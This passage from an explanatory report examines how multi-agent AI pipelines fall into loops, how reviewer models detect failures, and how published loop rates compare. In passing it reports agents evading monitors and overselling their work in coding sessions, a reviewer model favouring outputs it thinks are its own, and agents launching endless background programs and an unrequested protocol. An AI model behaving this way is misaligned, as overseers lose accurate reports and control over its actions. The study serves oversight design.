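| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Every method found the decisive step in the assembled teams' logs less often than a random guess would, even though those logs had at most ten steps. Giving GPT-4o the right answer helped it name the agent in every comparison, but did not always help it find the step. Zhang and colleagues' headline results are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, but no single method achieved both. The first is the average for reading the whole log, and the second is the average for judging one step at a time.

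Step accuracy fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps, but approximate answers were more useful. When GPT-4o read each Magentic-One log in full, it came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of cases, which might be close enough to find where a loop began. When their verdicts were totaled, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use these totals to decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

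OpenAI's o1 found the step somewhat more often than GPT-4o, but DeepSeek R1 did not. These models are old, and current models may do much better.

High scores on newer tests can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run, was right 67–96% of the time. Most failures in their collection of simulated customer-service runs happened because the agent gave up, and the label marks where it gave up. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step that had made success impossible and found one in only 66. On failures with such a step, the rule did little better than chance.

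Naagarajan and Streif therefore measure a reviewer's gain,

L = (accuracy of the reviewer) − (accuracy of the best rule that ignores the run's content)

By this measure, the tested methods showed no improvement on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

A loop may have no decisive step to label, because correcting one repeat might only delay the next. Experts could reasonably mark the first repeat, the last one, or the earlier mistake that led to the loop. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for several expert views of the same failure, which would suit loops better than a benchmark that accepts only one answer.

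Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether a reviewer can tell that a run has failed. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model judged 660 runs and called 99% of them failures. About 90% had failed, so most of its verdicts were right, but they gave almost no information about any particular run. Its stated probabilities were no more useful, ranking a random failed run above a random successful one only 43% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking runs by their number of steps achieved 72%, and ranking them by how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs achieved 79%.

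The Mistral model had a difficult task, because success depended on the final state of a database and a failed run could end with the same polite message as a successful one. It was also a small model with a single prompt. But Naagarajan and Streif cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Advani, in which no combination of five reviewer models and five prompting strategies exceeded 65% on a related benchmark.

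A developer could measure how accurately a reviewer model detects loops by planting them in healthy traces. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a similar method to train a fault-finding model. Another model writes failed runs and records where it put the error. Planted loops may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test should also include some real cases.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when loops are rare. Suppose 2% of the segments in a set of traces belong to degenerate loops, and a reviewer flags 90% of these and 5% of the healthy segments. In 1,000 segments, it flags 18 of the 20 looping segments and 49 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

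If r is the share of segments that are looping, s is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, then the share of correct flags is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

The next table keeps s at 90% and varies the other two numbers.

| Looping segments | False-alarm rate | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% |

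The 2% is hypothetical, but Transluce found similar rates of other serious faults in public coding sessions, with severe overselling in 1.8% and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Fault rates may therefore differ enough between pipelines that a reviewer whose flags are mostly correct in one could raise mostly false alarms in another.

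If a reviewer model had a 5% false-alarm rate, a harness that stopped at every flag would interrupt a healthy run about once every 20 segments. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using reviewer models to rank runs for human review, not to replace it. During a run, a flag could trigger a quick check, such as rerunning a failed test, instead of stopping the run.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

A second reviewer can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it rechecks the 67 flags with the same accuracy as the first reviewer. If its errors are independent, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 correct flags and 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms, so about 87% of the remaining flags will be correct. If it also tends to flag harmless repetition, as the first reviewer does, and confirms 60% of the false alarms, only about 36% will be correct.

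Errors that a reviewer shares with the worker or coordinator are more serious because they affect the cases the reviewer should catch. Suppose a coordinator gets 10% of its diagnoses wrong. A reviewer that independently misses 10% of these will let through errors in 1% of all cases. If the reviewer runs on the same model and accepts 60% of the wrong diagnoses, the figure rises to 6%. Testing the reviewer only on other models' mistakes might not reveal this weakness. Anthropic saw it in Project Vend's manager but did not measure how often the manager's errors matched the shopkeeper's.

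A reviewer may also favour work that it believes is its own. Anthropic had noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that another copy of Claude had produced them. To test for this bias, it had models grade the same examples of unacceptable behaviour with either Claude or another company's model named as the author. Mythos 5 showed no significant bias. However, this test measures only the effect of the author's name. Because the text was the same under both names, a preference for familiar wording would raise both scores equally and go undetected.

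### Summaries and endless revisions

A reviewer that reads only a summary can miss drift if the summary omits important details. For example, "The agents continued to work on the rounding error" could describe five failed attempts or five useful steps. Anthropic's review of training transcripts detected repeated retries from summaries, but Anthropic doesn't report how many cases the review missed. A safer design lets the reviewer open the full trace wherever the summary mentions continued work.

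A reviewer can also help create a loop. If it always returns criticism, the worker can keep making small changes, and both will appear productive. The "death spirals" in Google DeepMind's mathematics pipeline were cycles of this kind.

Anthropic's design experiments show a milder form of drift. The reviewer's scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, while the designs tended to become more complex. Yet the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. A harness can limit the damage by saving every version and stopping when several rounds bring no improvement. The reviewer could also require another round only for faults that prevent the user from completing a task, and mark other improvements as optional.

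The wording of a rubric can also make outputs converge. Both the worker and the reviewer in these experiments read the grading criteria, which included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality". According to Anthropic, phrases like this pushed the designs towards a similar look. The criteria also appeared to change the worker's first drafts, before the reviewer gave any feedback. When a pipeline's outputs become similar, developers should therefore check the rubric as well as the models.

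### Different models, fresh context and human checks

The evidence that a different model makes a better reviewer is mostly indirect. Transluce used GPT-5.6 Sol to challenge verdicts while developing its rubrics, but did not compare it with a second copy of the original reviewer. Changing the method can help even with the same model. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the responsible agent from the whole log, then check only that agent's steps, its step accuracy on Magentic-One's logs rose from 7.9% to 12.3%. This took 70% more tokens than checking every step.

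Giving the reviewer a fresh context has more direct support. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to check a draft of its safety assessment of Mythos 5 and gave it access to internal discussions. When Mythos Preview found its own earlier reviews there, it tended to write a very similar one, so Anthropic had to tell it to avoid them. A pipeline can hide earlier verdicts until the reviewer has reached its own. It should then reveal them, because a reviewer with no history can't detect that it keeps making the same request.

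Fresh context didn't make that review fully objective. Mythos Preview mistakenly said the assessment was about its own properties, and Anthropic found the tone slightly warmer than Mythos Preview's own list of concerns justified. Giving the reviewer a separate role may help, since Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make a worker criticise its own work.

People can catch errors that agents pass on to one another. In one of the 886 sessions, Claude was investigating a fault in a newly released change and included an alert that a worker agent had linked to the change. When the user asked whether the alert made sense, Claude noticed that it had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect, so the change couldn't have caused it. Claude acknowledged that this was the third time the user's doubts had uncovered a real mistake. Anthropic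 picked this session to illustrate the model's shortcomings, so it doesn't show how often users catch such errors.

Human review is slow. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent an average of about 27 minutes on each failed run. Human reviewers' time is best spent on "can't tell" verdicts, a sample of the other flags, and a random sample of unflagged segments, which can reveal loops that the reviewer model missed.

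The sample of unflagged segments has to be large. If a person reads 100 unflagged segments and finds no loops, the true rate among unflagged segments could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If only 2% of all segments are looping, that result can't rule out a reviewer that misses every loop. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 unflagged segments with no loops.

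## How often runs fall into loops

Published figures for how often language models loop range from about 12% to over 90%, largely because researchers count different things. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know which pattern researchers counted, the unit they counted it in, the length of the runs and the denominator. The measured rates come from benchmark tasks and conversations, while most of the evidence on agents that run for days or weeks is anecdotal.

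Suppose a developer runs a pipeline 100 times, for 200 turns each. Twenty runs enter a loop once and stay in it for 50 turns. Forty runs fail, including 15 of the 20 that looped.

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of runs loop? | 20/100 | 20% |
| What share of turns are in a loop? | 1,000/20,000 | 5% |
| What share of failed runs loop? | 15/40 | 37.5% |
| How likely is a working run to enter a loop on the next turn? | 20/19,000 | About 0.1% |

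All four rates describe the same runs. The second is the most useful for estimating wasted computing costs, and the fourth for predicting what would happen in longer runs. The third doesn't show that loops caused the failures, since some runs may have looped only after something else went wrong.

### Failures in multi-agent frameworks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* The frameworks included ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, and Microsoft's Magentic-One. The tasks were benchmark problems in areas such as programming and mathematics.

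The researchers first studied 150 traces closely to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
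| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), leaving the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Repeating steps is the most common kind of failure. Together with not recognising when to stop, it accounts for 28.1% of all failures. Both can occur in the same loop, for instance when an agent finishes its work but keeps running the final test.

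The 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. Converting them to shares of runs requires the average number of failures per run. If each kind of failure is counted at most once per run, an average of two failures would mean that 31% of runs contained repeated steps, and an average of four would mean 63%.

To check that people could apply the categories consistently, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

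κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human annotators reached 0.88.

OpenAI's o1, acting as a judge, labelled the larger collection. It agreed with human experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which is high because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. Both figures cover all the categories together, so they don't measure how well the judge recognises repeated steps.

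The shares for individual kinds of failure have changed between versions of the MAST paper, so *Maat* (2026), which matches a checking system's safeguards to MAST's categories, leaves those figures out.

### A later study of IT agents

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent investigating IT failures in the ITBench benchmark. They tested three 2025 models, Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The study is not an independent replication, because the team included Cemri and Pan. It also doesn't test coordinators, because the traces came from a single agent using tools.

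Repeated steps appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which seems to analyse the same traces, reports them in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. There are only about 100 Gemini traces, so the difference could be chance. Either way, a harness that stopped each run at its first repeated step would have stopped most of Gemini's successful runs.

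Sebin and colleagues class repetition as a non-fatal flaw, noting that an agent may query a measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Repeated queries make sense on a live system, but the instructions in *Think Locally* gave agents a stored snapshot of each incident, in which no service could recover.

In *Think Locally*, about 12% of GPT-OSS-120B's tool calls repeated an earlier one. Across the trajectories, the vast majority of repeats were failed calls that the agent retried without correcting. The successful runs must have escaped any such loops, so these repeats look more like temporary waste than attractor states.

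Failing to recognise when to stop was more closely linked to failure. For Kimi-K2, Sebin and colleagues report that this was 43% more common in failed runs than in successful ones, apparently meaning percentage points. In some of its failed runs, the agent also abandoned the incident after a minor tool error and began debugging its own investigation scripts. An agent can do this for a long time without repeating a step, so a count of repeated steps would miss it.

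### The available rates

The table includes the main measured rates from this and earlier sections. For runs with no fixed length, it gives the condition that ends the run, if known.

| Source | Pattern | Unit | Denominator | Run length | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Repeated steps | Failure | All failures in over 1,600 traces | Varies by task | 15.7% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Not recognising when to stop | Failure | All failures in over 1,600 traces | Varies by task | 12.4% |
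| *Think Locally* | Duplicate tool call, GPT-OSS-120B | Tool call | All its tool calls | Varies by task | About 12% |
| *Think Locally* | Repeated steps, Gemini-3-Flash | Run | Successful runs; failed runs | Varies by task | 71%; 59% |
| Sebin and colleagues | Repeated steps, Kimi-K2 | Run | Successful runs | Varies by task | Over 90% |
| Maiti and colleagues | Repetition, judged by hand | Conversation | 50 conversations between two base models | 25 turns | 70% |
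| Anthropic | "Spiritual bliss", Claude Opus 4 | Conversation | Automated safety tests | Up to 50 turns | About 13% |
| Anthropic | Circular talk about ending, Claude Mythos Preview | Conversation | 200 self-conversations | 30 turns | 55% |
| Pipis and colleagues | The same 30-token sequence at least 20 times, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen | Response | Responses to contest problems at temperature zero | Until the answer or length limit | 76% |

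Averaging these rates would be meaningless because it would mix tool calls with whole conversations, and harmless repetition with loops that prevented an answer. The first two rows also cover only failures, while the fifth covers only successful runs.

Even rates with the same unit may not be comparable. A 25-turn conversation has fewer chances to enter a loop than a 50-turn one. The pipeline's design also matters. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which applies MAST to systems that learn how to arrange their agents, notes that retraining the same method can produce a different arrangement. A loop rate for the method would therefore have to cover several trained versions.

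Combining sources could also count the same evidence twice. *Think Locally* presents shares for all 14 MAST categories as results from its own traces, but they match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal, so they can't count as a second measurement. Its count of 36 cases of repeated steps for Gemini-3-Flash is also hard to interpret. If there were 100 Gemini traces, the shares of 71% and 59% would imply at least 59 traces with repeated steps, so the count probably covers only some of the traces, such as those from failed runs.

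A failure category used in one study can also be missing from another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that work for different people and keep their information private. It has no category for repeated steps, on the grounds that these require a shared process. But an agent with a private context can still repeat its own actions, as the ITBench agent did, so the missing category doesn't show that no agents repeated steps.

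In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed around 10,000 runs from four benchmarks, using models that included GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, and sorted the failures by the ability the agent lacked. A loop could result from several missing abilities, so the traces would have to be labelled again to calculate a loop rate.

### Long simulations and open-ended runs

Longer runs give loops more time to form, but studies of long runs tend not to measure how often this happens. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each task was simple, but a run could use over 20 million tokens, and performance often deteriorated as the run went on.

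Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In some, the agent forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, while in others it entered what Backlund and Petersson call a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly related to when the context window filled up. The low recovery rate suggests that these loops would pass the stay test, but it doesn't show how often agents entered them.

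Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and in a version called Arena, several agents compete, each running one vending machine. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, tests of simulated businesses mainly score the accumulated financial result, which gives little information about why an agent succeeded or failed. A low balance could come from a loop, bad prices or forgotten orders. To calculate a loop rate, researchers would have to read the traces and mark when each loop began and ended.

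*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail. In one case study, the researchers tried to start endless loops with four different requests.

| Request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep checking for changed files until nothing changes | The agent, Ash, waited about three minutes, decided that the files were stable, and stopped |
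| Write the time of each check into a file, then monitor that file | Ash started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete |
| Compare notes with another agent, Flux | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, but resolved the confusion after about six minutes |
| Reply to every message from the other agent with thoughts and a further question | Ash and Flux exchanged messages for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens |

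The agents in the nine-day exchange were told to keep replying but not when to stop, so the exchange was not a spontaneous loop. They also went beyond repetition and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. The case shows that an open-ended instruction can keep agents busy for days, but not how often agents enter a loop without one.

The exchange also used few tokens for the number of days it lasted. It averaged under 7,000 a day, and the whole conversation would have fitted in a 200,000-token context window. An agent in a tight loop could use that many tokens within an hour. A rate per day can therefore replace a rate per turn only if the agents work at similar speeds.

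One of the four requests produced a long conversation, but 25% would not be a useful estimate of how often runs fall into loops. The researchers made each request more likely to cause a loop than the last, and they say they aimed to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate failure rates. They had the idea after a false alarm in which two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange and their owner shut one down. A user had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

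### Estimating the time until a loop

A share such as 70% says nothing about when the loops began. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, estimates how the risk of an event changes over time. The hazard at turn t, h(t), is the probability that the event happens on that turn if it has not happened before. The probability of getting through turn t without the event is

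S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The method can also use runs that end before the event occurs. Suppose a developer watches ten runs, and two enter a loop at turn 10. At turn 15, an unrelated server fault ends four of the other eight. One of the remaining four then enters a loop at turn 20.

The estimated risk of a loop by turn 20 is 40%, based on the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each run for as long as the developer could observe it. The chance of avoiding a loop was 8/10 at turn 10 and 3/4 at turn 20, so S(20) = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Dividing three loops by ten runs gives 30%, but this assumes the four interrupted runs would have reached turn 20 without a loop. Leaving those runs out gives 3/6, or 50%, but this discards the 15 turns they completed without a loop.

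This works because a server fault is unrelated to looping. If the four runs had instead finished their tasks, they could no longer loop, and 30% of runs would loop by turn 20. Treating finished runs as if they could still loop would overstate how often the pipeline loops. A run that ends because its harness detected a loop should count as a run that looped.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, presented at ICLR 2026 by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, applied survival analysis to 84,540 simulated runs across eight model families. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent could wait for a reward or claim it immediately, which ended the run. The analysis measured the time until an agent claimed the reward, so the study does not show how often runs fall into loops.

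The researchers varied whether the agents' choices were public, what kind of stress their assigned personality was under, and how they deliberated. They estimated survival curves, then fitted a regression to measure how each factor changed the hazard at different steps. A similar study of coordinators could test whether the risk of a loop rises after compaction or after the reviewer rejects work.

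In their results, agents that gave in early offered more impulsive explanations, while those that gave in later more often mentioned fatigue or weighed costs and benefits. If loops also have different causes at different stages, a remedy that prevents early loops may have little effect on later ones.

Claiming the reward ended the run, whereas an agent can leave a loop and enter another, so a survival curve for the first loop would not show how much time runs spend looping. Researchers would also need to estimate the chance of leaving a loop on each turn, as in the two-state example.

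### A worked example with 35 loops in 50 conversations

Of the 50 conversations between base models that Maiti and colleagues started, 35 became repetitive within 25 turns. If the risk were the same on every turn, the hazard h would satisfy

(1 − h)^25 = 15/50 = 0.3

so h = 1 − 0.3^(1/25), or about 4.7% per turn. The chance of avoiding repetition for 100 turns would be 0.3^4, or 0.8%, so about 99% of conversations would be repetitive by then. Because both models write once in each turn, the risk per message would be only about 2.4%.

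Sampling error has little effect on this prediction. Plausibly, 56% to 81% of runs have fallen into a loop by turn 25. At a constant risk per turn, that range implies a risk of 3.2% to 6.4%, and 96% to 99.9% of runs would have fallen into a loop by turn 100. The assumption that the risk is constant is a greater source of doubt.

If the risk were constant, two or three of the 50 conversations would have become repetitive on the first turn, about 11 within the first five turns, and only 4 in the last five. Maiti and colleagues don't report when each conversation began to repeat, but they say conversations stayed coherent for several steps before the first signs of repetition. This suggests the risk was lower at the start and rose later, which fits the evidence that repeated text makes further repetition more likely.

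The risk of repetition may also have differed between conversations. If 70% of openings always led to repetition within 25 turns and the other 30% never did, the result would be the same 35 of 50, but the share at turn 100 would still be 70%. The result at turn 25 fits both this case and a constant risk, so it is a poor basis for predicting longer conversations.

The choice of detector adds some uncertainty. Maiti and colleagues labeled runs by hand and also used an automatic rule, which detected convergence when the difference between consecutive outputs was below a cutoff three times in a row. Of the differences they measured, difference in meaning gave the clearest signal. But they chose the cutoffs by comparing them with the hand labels, so the rule isn't an independent check on the 35.

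The 4.7% figure does not apply to pipelines with tools, either, and a coordinator's risk of looping could be higher or lower. Unlike the two base models, a coordinator has a task and receives test results and files that can interrupt a loop, but failed tool calls and old notes can also start one.

### What raises and lowers published rates

People tend to publish the most striking transcripts, such as Project Vend's overnight conversations between the manager and the shopkeeper. Five such nights would suggest a serious problem if they came from ten nights and a rare one if they came from 200, but the published transcript could be the same in both cases. Other loops may never be reported because developers fix them before release.

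Faults in the harness can cause loops that are weak evidence about the model. Flux mistook its own messages for another agent's because the software labelled them with its user ID. A clearer label might have prevented the confusion without any change to the model. A loop rate for the whole pipeline should still include such loops, since its users have to deal with them, but they can mislead someone comparing models.

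Detectors that look for identical text or actions miss loops whose wording varies, which lowers the measured rate. False alarms raise it. If a detector catches a share s of looping runs and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and it flags a share q of all runs, then the true share of looping runs is

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of runs. If it catches 90% of loops and wrongly flags 5% of healthy runs, the true loop rate is about 6%. If it catches half the loops and wrongly flags 2% of healthy runs, the true rate is about 17%. A rate published without the detector's accuracy could therefore be much too high or much too low.

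Most of the rates also come from older models. Cemri and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and the base models in the conversation study are of a similar age. Newer models may be less likely to loop on any one turn, and Anthropic found very few identical retries when it reviewed training data from Claude Opus 5. However, developers give newer models longer tasks. If an older model has a 0.1% chance of entering a loop on each turn, about 18% of its 200-turn runs will loop at least once. If a newer model has half that chance per turn but runs for 800 turns, the share rises to about 33%.
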